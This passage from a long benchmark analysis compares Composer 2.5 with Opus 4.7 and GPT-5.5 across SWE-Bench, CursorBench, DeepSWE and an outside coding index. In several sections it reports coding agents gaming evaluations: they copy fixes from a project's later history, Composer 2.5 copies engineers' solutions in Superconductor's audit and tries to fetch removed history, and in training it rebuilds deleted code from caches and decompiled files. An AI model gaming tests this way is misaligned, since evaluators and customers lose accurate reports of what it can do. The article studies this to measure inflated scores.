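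Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, reviewed a sample of SWE-Bench Pro attempts. According to TokenKarma's account of that review, about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's used a fix from the project's history. Those shares aren't enough to calculate what the models would have scored without access to the fixes, because they might have solved many of the same tasks anyway.

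Faulty tests may account for part of the drops on this benchmark. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, software engineers reviewed SWE-Bench Pro and judged 249 of the 731 tasks, or 34.1%, to be broken. One common fault is a test that requires details missing from the task description. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a case in which the tests tried to import a piece of code that existed only in the original developer's version, so a correct solution written another way failed. An agent that copies the original fix passes such a test, but without access to that fix it may solve the problem correctly and still fail. Faulty tests should matter less on SWE-Bench Multilingual, because Khandpur manually removed tasks of this kind.

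### Reruns by other testers

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the same 300 SWE-Bench Multilingual tasks in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, with and without access to the changes developers had made after each bug report. The rest of the set-up stayed the same. Without access to those changes, Opus 4.7's score fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT-5.5's moved by about a point or less. Kimi K2.6, from the same family as the model Composer 2.5 is built on, lost five points.

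Opus 4.7's eight-point drop is nearly twice what Cursor found at max effort and slightly more than Composer 2.5 lost in Cursor's test. Each figure from Zheng and colleagues comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference. They did not test Composer 2.5, but their lower figure for Opus 4.7 is still five points above Composer 2.5's strict score from Cursor. Both testers found that GPT-5.5 lost less than Opus 4.7 at comparable or default settings, so GPT-5.5's standard score is more trustworthy than Opus 4.7's.

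In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division report a result that conflicts with Cursor's. They ran SWE-Bench Pro five times per model without internet access, first with the later history in place and then without it. Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points, falling from 57.45% to 50.58%, whereas Cursor had measured a loss of less than one point. GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points. Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer models than in older ones, but the Opus 4.6 result suggests that the harness can matter as much as the model's age.

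The prompt also affects how much a model gains from access to a project's later history. With its normal prompt, Qwen3.6 27B, a small open-weight model, scored 51.4% with that history available and 49.7% without it. When Gupta and colleagues told it to study the project's history before editing, it scored 66.8%. The 7.5-point drop for Composer 2.5 therefore applies to Cursor's prompt and harness, and a tester using different ones could find a larger or smaller drop.

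Neither group reran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the published answers sealed off. Its tasks need the internet, as Gupta and colleagues point out. These studies therefore have no sealed result to compare with Composer 2.5's tie with Opus 4.7 on that benchmark.

### Superconductor's rerun

Superconductor sells a shared workspace for software teams and their coding agents, and builds custom benchmarks from customers' own code. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that public leaderboards are a poor guide and that its own tests are sound. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes the company's tests of agents on its own codebase, which is written with the web framework Ruby on Rails.

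The benchmark has ten tasks, each taken from a substantial change that Superconductor's engineers had already made. During a routine check, one of Composer 2.5's solutions looked suspiciously like the engineers' original. The log showed that the model had searched the company's past changes, found the right one and copied it.

Superconductor then audited 339 attempts by 38 combinations of model, harness and settings. In 49 attempts, the agent had retrieved the engineers' solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 of these and used it as a guide in the other 17. Grok 4.5 made 20 of the 49 attempts, Composer 2.5 made seven and Opus models made none. Of Composer 2.5's seven, three used the standard variant in Cursor, three used Fast and one ran in Grok Build.

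The company removed the later history, blocked GitHub and ran the benchmark again. Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th, and Grok 4.5 at extra high effort fell from 1st to 8th. The audit found no use of the original solutions in the rerun, but Composer 2.5 in Cursor was one of only two agents that tried to fetch the missing history.

The change is in the same direction as in Cursor's study, but its size is harder to interpret. With only ten tasks, a few changed results can move a model several places in the ranking, which also depends on how the other agents did. Using private code doesn't protect a benchmark if the agent can reach the finished version of that code.

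### Whether the restrictions blocked legitimate help

A strict rerun can also remove things a developer would normally use, such as online documentation and older project history that may explain why the code looks as it does. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that some SWE-Bench issues contain links or images that an agent without web access can't open. The researchers blocked the web anyway because they considered leaked answers the greater risk.

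Cursor's strict environment removes more than it needs to. It blocks nearly all of the web and deletes the whole history, including the part that already existed when the bug was reported. Some of Composer 2.5's 7.5-point drop could therefore come from working without documentation, which would lower a model's score more if the model had learned less about the library.

Still, retrieved answers are probably the main cause. Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points at max effort under the same restrictions, so few tasks can depend on outside documentation. Zheng and colleagues removed only changes made after the bug report, which no developer could have consulted at the time, yet Opus 4.7 lost eight points. Superconductor left the older history and most of the web available, and Composer 2.5 fell eight places anyway. Separating the two causes properly would require rerunning Composer 2.5 on SWE-Bench Multilingual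 with documentation available and only the fixes blocked.

### Workarounds during training

Cursor had seen similar behaviour before the release. In its launch post, five weeks before the study, it reported that Composer 2.5 had found increasingly sophisticated workarounds in synthetic training tasks such as rebuilding deleted features.

In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code. It worked out the file's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function, meaning its name and the inputs it takes. In another, it found compiled Java code and translated it back into readable form to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Both workarounds took skill, but not the skill the task was meant to exercise. Cursor discovered both cases using monitoring agents.

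If some training tasks contain traces of the answer, a model can learn to search for them. Gui (2026) makes this argument about coding models in general in *Coding or Cheating?*, after finding that nearly every model tested searched for the answer even in an environment that did not contain it. This could plausibly explain Composer 2.5's behaviour, though Cursor has not shown that the workarounds in training caused the lookups in the benchmark.

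Some of Composer 2.5's 6.1-point gain over Composer 2 on SWE-Bench Multilingual may come from looking up published fixes more often rather than from better coding. Cursor's study doesn't include a score for Composer 2 with the published answers sealed off, so the size of that share is unknown.

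## Cursor's private benchmark

CursorBench is the only test in the launch table on which Cursor ran all three models itself. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, between Opus 4.7's 64.8% at max effort and 61.6% at extra high. This is reasonable evidence that the two models did about equally well on the work of Cursor's engineers, inside Cursor's software. It doesn't establish which was better, and Composer 2.5 did relatively worse on the next version of the benchmark.

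### How Cursor makes the tasks

Cursor presented the benchmark in a blog post on 11 March 2026. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the tasks come from Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave an agent. The request becomes the task, and the finished code serves as a reference solution.

In version 3, the median request is 390 characters, or roughly 70 words, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 characters for the public benchmarks in *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked part of the original Python benchmark.

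Cursor deliberately keeps the requests vague because engineers rarely write out everything an agent needs to know. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's testing, describes two of the tasks. One consists of a stack trace (a program's record of where it crashed) and the word "fix". In the other, the request identifies the wrong part of the program as the cause, to test whether the model will challenge the mistake or follow it.

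### An example: the retry-loop bug

Cursor has published a shortened version of one bug report. A program makes up to three attempts to send a scoring request, stopping when one succeeds. An engineer noticed that the second and third attempts had succeeded, but the program still reported failure after three attempts and gave a cancelled request as the last error. The task consists of this complaint, a pointer to 35 lines of code, and the program's logs.

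To find the cause, an agent has to reason roughly as follows:

1. It reads the 35 lines and finds nothing in them that explains the message.
2. It checks the logs from the live system. They also contain warnings from the live service that have nothing to do with the bug, and an agent could waste its time on those.
3. It looks beyond the source code to esbuild, a tool that translates the program into an older form of JavaScript before it runs. The loop contains a newer keyword, `using`, which cleans up a resource automatically at the end of each pass. In version 0.20.2, esbuild translates this keyword incorrectly. The translated code stores any error in a variable and doesn't clear it before the next pass.
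4. It concludes that the error from the failed attempt is still in that variable when a later attempt succeeds, and that the clean-up code then raises it again.

An agent that trusts the source code will never find this bug, because the fault is in the translation.

### How Cursor grades the answers

For each task, Cursor loads the codebase, gives the agent the request and runs the agent as it would run for a customer. Cursor runs the whole set several times and combines the results. The published percentage is a correctness score, and Cursor lists cost, tokens and steps separately.

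Cursor also assesses code quality and behaviour, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*. It has separate tests for particular habits, such as leaving the code alone when the user has only asked a question, and writes a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each test.

It is less clear how Cursor decides whether an answer is correct. A test script can check a bug fix, but a plan or a code review needs some kind of judgement. *CursorBench v3.1* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, notes that Cursor does not publish its scoring criteria. This is a weakness because Cursor criticises public benchmarks for rejecting correct solutions that differ from the expected one, and nobody outside the company can check whether CursorBench has the same fault.

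### Scores from different versions

Cursor replaces or adds tasks every few months, and the scores can change a great deal when it does.

| Version | Tasks | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Editing, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and bug fixing | 61.3% | not listed |
| 3.1 | Added codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and code review | 52.2% | 63.2% |
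| 3.2 | Added instruction following and advanced tool use | not listed | 56.1% |
| 4.0 | Added long tasks, including investigations and managing jobs | not listed | 27.7% |
| 4.1 | Changed the instruction-following tasks and raised the time limit | not listed | not listed |

On version 3.1 of the test, Composer 2.5 beat Composer 2 by 11 points. Composer 2's score of 61.3% in March and Composer 2.5's score of 63.2% in May aren't directly comparable, because Cursor changed the test in between and tightened or corrected the grading of some editing tasks.

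There is no fixed way to convert a score from one version of the benchmark to the next. Composer 2 scored 9.1 points lower on version 3.1 than on version 3.0, while its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored only 4.1 points lower.

Opus 4.7 is easy to misjudge for the same reason. Anthropic's April announcement included a quotation putting it above 70% on CursorBench, against 58% for Opus 4.6. Those figures almost certainly come from version 3.0, on which Cursor gave Opus 4.6 a score of 58.2%. Comparing that 70% with Composer 2.5's 63.2% gives a gap of about seven points, but the gap on version 3.1 is 1.6 points.

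### Effort settings and rank

Cursor tested Opus 4.7 at five effort settings and GPT-5.5 at four. It lists a single score for Composer 2.5, 63.2%.

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 64.8% | not listed |
| Extra high | 61.6% (default) | 64.3% |
| High | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Medium | 52.7% | 59.2% (default) |
| Low | 48.3% | 48.8% |

Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.7 at every effort setting except max, and GPT-5.5 at every setting except extra high. Opus 4.7's score varies by 16.5 points across effort settings, ten times its lead over Composer 2.5 at max. The claim that Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.7 therefore depends on comparing it with Opus 4.7's default setting rather than max.

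That comparison makes sense for a customer who never changes the setting. It does not show which model is more capable, because Opus 4.7 can score higher, at a higher price per task, if the user asks it to think longer.

The seller chooses a model's default effort setting. Composer 2.5's lead would be 3.8 points instead of 1.6 against Opus 4.7 at high effort, the default in Anthropic's API. Cursor's launch table listed each rival's scores at both its default and highest settings, so readers could see that the ranking depended on the setting.

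Some rankings compare models at different effort settings. Digital Applied reproduced a list of seven models from BenchLM, a site that tracks benchmarks, and concluded that Composer 2.5 came second. The list has Opus 4.7 at max effort but GPT-5.5 at medium. With both at their highest setting, Composer 2.5 comes third.

Cursor (2026) warns below its version 3.1 table that small differences "may not be statistically meaningful". It has not disclosed the number of tasks, so nobody else can calculate the standard error. CursorBench would need about 7,200 tasks for the 1.6-point gap between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 to reach two standard errors, by the same unpaired calculation as for the public benchmarks. A paired comparison would need about 1,600 if the two models got different results on a tenth of the tasks. SWE-Bench Pro, a large benchmark by current standards, has 731 public tasks.

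The 11-point gain over Composer 2 is much safer, since about 160 tasks would be enough for that.

### Composer 2.5 on later versions

Sixteen entries, counting each effort setting separately, have scores on both version 3.1 and version 3.2, which dates from the summer of 2026. Composer 2.5 lost the most points between the two versions. Eight of the sixteen entries are shown below. Fable 5 is a later and more expensive Anthropic model.

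| Model and effort | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | 58.4% | −5.9 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 59.2% | 53.8% | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62.6% | 58.4% | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.8, extra high | 62.1% | 59.4% | −2.7 |
| Fable 5, max | 72.9% | 70.5% | −2.4 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 63.8% | 62.3% | −1.5 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 58.4% | 58.0% | −0.4 |

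The new tasks tested instruction following and advanced tool use, so Composer 2.5 was probably weaker at these than at the tasks in version 3.1. Changes to Cursor's harness between the two rounds may also have affected its score.

Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.8 at high effort by 4.8 points on version 3.1 but trailed it by 1.9 on version 3.2. Cursor lists no version 3.2 score for Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7 had dropped as much between versions at extra high effort as Opus 4.8 did, it would have scored about 59% at its default setting, nearly three points above Composer 2.5. This is only a guess based on a related model, but it suggests that Composer 2.5's lead at default settings depended on the benchmark's mix of tasks at launch.

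Version 4.0 was harder for every model. Cursor reported a score of 27.7% for Composer 2.5, which ranked 73rd of 81 entries, and 57.8% for the top entry, Opus 5.5 at max effort. Most of the models above Composer 2.5 were newer. But Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at medium effort and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort, which had both scored lower than Composer 2.5 on version 3.2, now scored higher. Composer 2.5 therefore seems to have done a little worse on the long tasks than its nearest competitors.

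The latest version, 4.1, was released after 9 November. Cursor lists 53 entries for it, but they don't include Composer 2.5, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4%. Cursor has published scores for both Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 only on version 3.1.

### What Cursor gains by keeping the tasks private

Cursor argues that private tasks avoid the contamination that affects public benchmarks, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that CursorBench avoids it completely.

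The strong version of that claim is contradicted by the accidental leak of Cursor's codebase into Grok 4.5's training data. Because of the leak, Cursor left CursorBench out of the model's launch results. Keeping tasks private does more to keep them out of other companies' training data than out of the owner's, and Cursor is the only company with both the tasks and a coding model to train.

Cursor has reported no such leak for Composer 2.5, and it had a reason to keep its codebase out of training. When it chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2, it compared the candidates partly by how well they predicted Cursor's internal code, and it kept measuring this during training. The measurement would be of little use if the model had already trained on the same code. This evidence is indirect, though, and code can still leak into training by accident, as it did with Grok 4.5.

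Cursor also argues that its tasks resemble real work. The retry-loop bug and the sizes of the changes support this. But the tasks come from sessions by Cursor's own engineers, who build an AI code editor and the systems behind it. A team that maintains a bank's Java programs or the software in a car may get different results.

Cursor also runs controlled experiments with real users, which could show whether CursorBench predicts what customers prefer. But Digital Applied says outsiders cannot check those results either.

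CursorBench has another advantage over the public scores in the launch table because Cursor ran all three models in one harness and, as far as its technical report shows, on one computing platform. This removes a large source of error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the amount of computing resources shifted Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by six points.

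### Whether Cursor can fairly grade its own model

Cursor writes the tasks, runs the test, sets the grading criteria and sells one of the models. Outsiders can't download the tasks or the harness, so no one has reproduced the scores. BenchLM displays them but leaves them out of its overall rankings because the benchmark belongs to one of the competitors. The research organisation Epoch AI also lists CursorBench, but it copies the numbers from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing doesn't independently confirm them.

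The conflict of interest has grown since the launch because Cursor's new owner also controls Grok, as the market-research company IDC (2026) noted in September.

A benchmark can favour its owner's model without any dishonesty. Composer 2.5 had trained with the tools in Cursor's harness, whereas Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had to use tools their developers hadn't built. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives some evidence that this matters. On an Artificial Analysis index, Composer 2.5 beat both rivals when they also ran in Cursor's terminal program, but trailed them when they ran at their highest effort in their own companies' harnesses.

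The difference matters most to a developer choosing between Composer 2.5 in Cursor and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, because CursorBench has no result for the second option.

Cursor may also reduce the disadvantage by adapting its harness to rival models. It attributed part of the CursorBench score of Fable 5.2, a model from autumn 2026, to improvements in the prompt and the harness, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, cited by the score catalogue LLM Reference. It is not known whether Cursor made similar improvements for Opus 4.7 in May.

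Cursor's training process is another possible source of bias. Cursor tracked Composer 2's results on CursorBench tasks during reinforcement learning, and it used the same general training method for Composer 2.5. A company that watches one test throughout development can end up favouring changes that raise its score, even if the model never trains on the tasks.

If this effect were strong, Composer 2.5 should have improved on Kimi K2.5 much more on CursorBench than on other benchmarks. In Cursor's own runs, Composer 2.5 failed 46% fewer tasks than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench 3.1 and 42% fewer on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Multilingual. Its score rose more on CursorBench (31.3 points, against 22.0 and 14.7), but Kimi K2.5 had the most room to improve there, having scored only 31.9%. The training seems to have helped about as much on the public tests as on Cursor's own, though Composer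 2.5's tendency to look up published fixes probably inflates its gain on SWE-Bench Multilingual.

The comparison with Opus 4.7 gives more reason for doubt. At extra high effort, Opus 4.7 scored 1.6 points below Composer 2.5 on CursorBench but 7.0 points above it on SWE-Bench Multilingual when the models couldn't access the answers. Cursor ran both tests with its own software, so the harness is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance may explain some of it, but the rest probably comes from the tasks, because Cursor trained Composer on simulated Cursor sessions and CursorBench consists of real ones. Composer's advantage would then help customers whose work resembles those sessions but be of little use to others. Composer 2.5 also did poorly on DeepSWE, an outside benchmark.

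#### What a rival's high score shows

Cursor's defenders can point out that Fable 5 outscored Composer 2.5 on version 3.1 at both max effort (72.9%, a lead of 9.7 points) and low effort (64.2%). Cursor published these results, and its staff helped promote them. In its article, Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because Cursor sells every major company's models as well as its own.

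Fable 5's score shows that Cursor's own model doesn't always win on the company's benchmark, and that the benchmark can detect a much stronger model. Cursor's team suspected that Fable 5 was cheating, so it read the logs of the model's work on the hardest tasks and concluded that the solutions were real.

But Fable 5's clear win doesn't rule out a bias of a few points, which would be enough to change the comparison between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7. Suppose familiarity with the harness and the type of task added five points to Composer 2.5's score. Without them, it would have scored 58.2%, which is behind Opus 4.7 at high effort and GPT-5.5 at medium, and Fable 5 would still have won easily.

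Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the article advertises its model. Cursor earns money from selling Fable 5, so a high score for this expensive rival doesn't necessarily hurt Cursor.

Cursor's later results for its own products are better evidence of good faith. It published Composer 2.5's score of 27.7% on version 4.0 while the model was still on sale. On version 4.1, Grok 4.7, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, scored 48.6%, lower than 21 other entries. A company that was manipulating the scores would probably have given its own new model a higher one. These results still can't show whether Composer 2.5 had an advantage of a few points in May, because an honest tester can favor its own model without knowing it.

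## Tests by outside evaluators

Independent tests support the launch claim on short tasks and contradict it on long ones. In May 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored Composer 2.5 within four points of Opus 4.7 on its index of coding agents. It then replaced one of the index's three benchmarks with DeepSWE, a set of longer, newly written tasks, and began grading another more strictly, and the gap grew to 12 points. Composer 2.5 solved 16% of the DeepSWE tasks, against 40% for Opus 4.7 and 64% for GPT-5.5.

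### The Coding Agent Index in May 2026

The Coding Agent Index is the average of an agent's scores on three equally weighted benchmarks. The agent makes three attempts at every task. In the index's first version, SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA tested code changes, Terminal-Bench 2.0 tested command-line work and SWE-Atlas-QnA tested how well the agent understands a codebase. In SWE-Atlas-QnA, from the company Scale AI, the agent traces how part of a program works and answers a question about it in writing.

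Artificial Analysis published its results for Composer 2.5 on 20 May, two days after the model's release. Composer 2.5 scored 62 in Cursor CLI, Cursor's terminal program. Opus 4.7 scored 66 at max effort in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 65 at extra high effort in Codex, but both cost far more per task. Each model ran in its own company's harness, so the scores compare the combinations of model and harness that developers choose between.

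Composer 2.5 had also gained 14 points on its predecessor, but nearly all of that came from one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | 12% | 47% | 35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 69% | 72% | 3 |
| Index | 48 | 62 | 14 |

Composer 2.5's 47% on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA was comparable to Opus 4.7's score at max effort, but some of the 35-point gain may come from copied fixes. The benchmark's name suggests that it consists of hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and Composer 2.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro later fell sharply in Cursor's strict rerun. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* first mentions a check for reward hacking in August, three months after Artificial Analysis tested Composer 2.5.

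On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis found that Composer 2.5 scored two points higher than Composer 2, while Cursor reported a gain of 7.6 points. Artificial Analysis scored Composer 2 about two points higher than Cursor did, and Composer 2.5 about three points lower. Luck on individual attempts could produce differences of that size, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that the true gain was smaller than 7.6 points.

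### How the index changed

Artificial Analysis has revised the index seven times since May, and two early revisions matter most for Composer 2.5. In June, version 1.1 replaced SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA with DeepSWE. In July, version 1.2 ended partial credit on SWE-Atlas-QnA, so an answer had to meet every grading criterion to count. That test has 124 questions and 1,306 criteria, an average of about 10.5 per question.

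Composer 2.5's index score fell from 62 to 38 as a result, although the model had not changed. By simple arithmetic, the switch to DeepSWE accounts for about 10 points of the drop (a fall from 47% to 16% on one of three benchmarks) and the stricter grading for about 14 (from 72% to 31%). The 62 and the 38 come from different versions of the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises readers to compare scores within one version.

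The table below does that for version 1.3, which was current in July and August. Its figures come from two Artificial Analysis comparison pages, *Claude CodeとCursor CLI* and *CodexとCursor CLI*.

| Model and effort | Harness | Index | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | Codex | 61 | 64% | 84% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | Codex | 54 | 57% | 76% | 31% |
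| Opus 4.7, max | Claude Code | 50 | 40% | 74% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | Cursor CLI | 46 | 37% | 73% | 28% |
| Opus 4.7, medium | Cursor CLI | 45 | 32% | 71% | 34% |
| Opus 4.7, medium | Claude Code | 40 | 27% | 71% | 23% |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor CLI | 38 | 16% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | Cursor CLI | 37 | 17% | 65% | 28% |
| Composer 2 | Cursor CLI | 27 | 0% | 65% | 18% |

Opus 4.7 at max effort now led Composer 2.5 by 12 points, and GPT-5.5 at extra high effort led it by 23. DeepSWE accounts for about two thirds of each gap. The 12-point gap is more than three standard errors by the same unpaired calculation used for the launch scores, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

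At medium effort in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 lost most of its lead on the index, scoring only two points more than Composer 2.5. It kept most of its lead on DeepSWE, where it was still 11 points ahead.

Composer 2.5 did best on SWE-Atlas-QnA. It matched GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Codex, beat Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Claude Code by eight points and trailed Opus 4.7 at max effort by six. It seems to read and explain code about as well as its more expensive rivals. Its closest match overall was OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, at medium effort. The two scored within three points of each other on every benchmark when both ran in Cursor CLI.

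The Terminal-Bench results here also differ from those in the launch table, where Composer 2.5 tied with Opus 4.7 running without thinking. At max effort in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 led by seven points. After Artificial Analysis moved to the corrected Terminal-Bench 2.1 in August, its *Claude Code vs. Cursor CLI* put the lead at ten points, 78% to 68%. With 89 tasks, ten points is only 1.5 standard errors, but a small lead for Opus 4.7 is now a better guess than a tie.

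Artificial Analysis lists identical scores for the standard and Fast variants of Composer 2.5 on all three benchmarks. This agrees with Cursor's statement that the variants are equally intelligent, but may not independently confirm it. Separate runs of the two variants would seldom give the same scores, to the nearest point, on all three benchmarks, so Artificial Analysis may have tested only one variant and used its scores for both.

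By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised all three benchmarks. It replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it.

### What DeepSWE tests

The startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in late May 2026, about a week after Composer 2.5 came out. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore finished all three models before the tasks were public, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on the tasks.

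DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Most projects supply a single task, so knowing one project well helps an agent very little. Datacurve pays engineers to invent the tasks. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk by one of Datacurve's founding engineers, says that many of them are maintainers of or core contributors to the project their task is based on. Nobody merged the solutions into the projects, so an agent can't copy them from a project's later history.

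The tasks are also much larger than those in SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison below combines figures from Datacurve that VentureBeat reported.

| | DeepSWE | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the request | 2,158 characters | 4,614 characters |
| Average code added in the reference solution | 668 lines in 7 files | 120 lines in 5 files |
| Correct solutions that the tests rejected | 1.1% | 24% |
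| Wrong solutions that the tests accepted | 0.3% | 8.5% |

The last two rows come from an audit in which Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, collected three attempts per task from ten model configurations, and asked a language model to judge whether each solution worked. The judge can be wrong, and Datacurve's later technical report describes the percentages as disagreements between the tests and the judge, not as proven errors. Still, the difference between 24% and 1.1% is too large for a few bad judgements to explain.

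DeepSWE's tests grade how a program behaves. Shi gives the example of a request that a program run hooks, which are pieces of code that a user attaches to it, both synchronously and asynchronously. The program runs a synchronous hook and moves on, but an asynchronous hook takes time and the program has to wait for it.

1. The agent reads the request and explores the project to find where the change belongs. Nobody tells it which files to edit.
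2. It writes the code. It can also write its own tests, since the instructions neither ask for them nor forbid them.
3. When it stops, the grader calls the new feature from outside. It attaches a synchronous hook and checks that the hook ran, then attaches a slow asynchronous hook and checks that the program waited for it to finish.
4. The task counts as solved only if both checks pass. The names and structure of the agent's internal code don't matter.

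In the failures that Datacurve examined, Claude models often completed the synchronous half of a task but not the asynchronous half. In one case, Opus 4.7 correctly added a feature to the synchronous version of a program's engine but never added it to the asynchronous version. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest stated requirements of any model in the review, which may explain much of its lead. A language model sorted the failures, which came from about 90 attempts per model, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

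On Datacurve's leaderboard at launch, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 56%, Opus 4.7 54% and Kimi K2.6 24%. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, each configuration runs the whole set four times without internet access. Running out of time or context (the text a model can take in at once) counts as a failure, Epoch AI says. Composer 2.5 is absent because Datacurve runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple open harness, and Composer 2.5 has no API.

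DeepSWE contains few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising code, which take up a lot of developers' working time, and none in Java or C++. It uses only fairly popular open-source projects. Datacurve sells training data for coding models, so it gains commercially if its customers believe that models still have much to learn. However, it has published the tasks, the agents' logs and the grading software, so others can check the results.

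### Objections to the common harness

Mini-SWE-agent gives a model one tool, a command line. GPT and Claude models were trained with special editing tools that they cannot use there, and Datacurve acknowledges that this could keep them from performing at their best. Some developers go further and argue that they can learn little about products from a benchmark that runs every model in the same harness, because each product has its own.

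Datacurve replies that running every model in the same harness isolates the model's contribution. If GPT-5.5 scores highest in mini-SWE-agent, for example, Codex can't be the reason. Shi also reports that models did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in their own companies' harnesses, but that check used only ten tasks, all from SWE-Bench Pro. A score on ten tasks has a standard error of around 15 points, so the check could have missed a large difference.

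Better evidence comes from comparing Datacurve's scores with those of Artificial Analysis, which ran the same tasks in the companies' own products. If mini-SWE-agent held models back, they should have scored higher elsewhere. Opus 4.7 scored 54% in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in Claude Code at max effort. GPT-5.5 scored 70% in mini-SWE-agent and 64% in Codex at extra high effort. These figures don't support the complaint that the simple harness is worse, though they don't prove it is better, since the testers' time limits and other settings may have differed.

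An older benchmark shows the same pattern. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. However, the Codex run took under two minutes per task, compared with seven in mini-SWE-agent, so GPT-5.5 may just have reasoned less in Codex.

The harness can still affect scores a great deal. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved 57% of the tasks in Codex but only 37% in Cursor CLI. Opus 4.7 at medium effort solved 27% in Claude Code and 32% in Cursor CLI. CursorBench runs every model in Cursor's harness, where GPT-5.5 apparently does much worse on long tasks, so the benchmark may underrate it. Opus 4.7 shows no sign of a similar handicap.

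### Why Composer 2.5 scored so low

These objections don't explain Composer 2.5's low score, because Artificial Analysis tested it in Cursor CLI, the harness it was trained in. A poor fit with the harness could only have lowered its rivals' scores. Opus 4.7 at medium effort still solved twice as many DeepSWE tasks as Composer 2.5 in Cursor CLI (32%), and GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many (37%). Those leads are 2.9 and 3.7 standard errors. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Composer 2.5 beat both rivals in Cursor CLI on the May version of the index, so the order reversed when the tests changed.

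The two main remaining explanations for the fall from 47% on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA to 16% on DeepSWE are DeepSWE's lack of published answers and the length of its tasks.

#### No answers to copy

Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro when Cursor blocked access to the published answers. If the same block had lowered its score equally on Artificial Analysis's harder selection, it would have scored about 26% there instead of 47%. Looking up answers would then explain two thirds of the 31-point fall. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has measured how often Composer 2.5 looked up answers in the Artificial Analysis runs.

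Opus 4.7 had scored about the same as Composer 2.5 on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA and also sometimes copied fixes from a project's history, yet it solved 40% of the tasks in DeepSWE. If lookups explain the gap between the two models' DeepSWE scores, Composer 2.5 must have depended on them far more than Opus 4.7 did, but on SWE-Bench Multilingual it depended on them only slightly more.

Faulty tests should have pushed the scores in the other direction. SWE-Bench Pro's tests reject many correct solutions and DeepSWE's reject very few, so an agent that solved problems equally well on both should score higher on DeepSWE.

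#### Longer tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*. The agent then solves the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of meeting one requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 83% | 16% |
| 91% | 39% |
| 96% | 66% |

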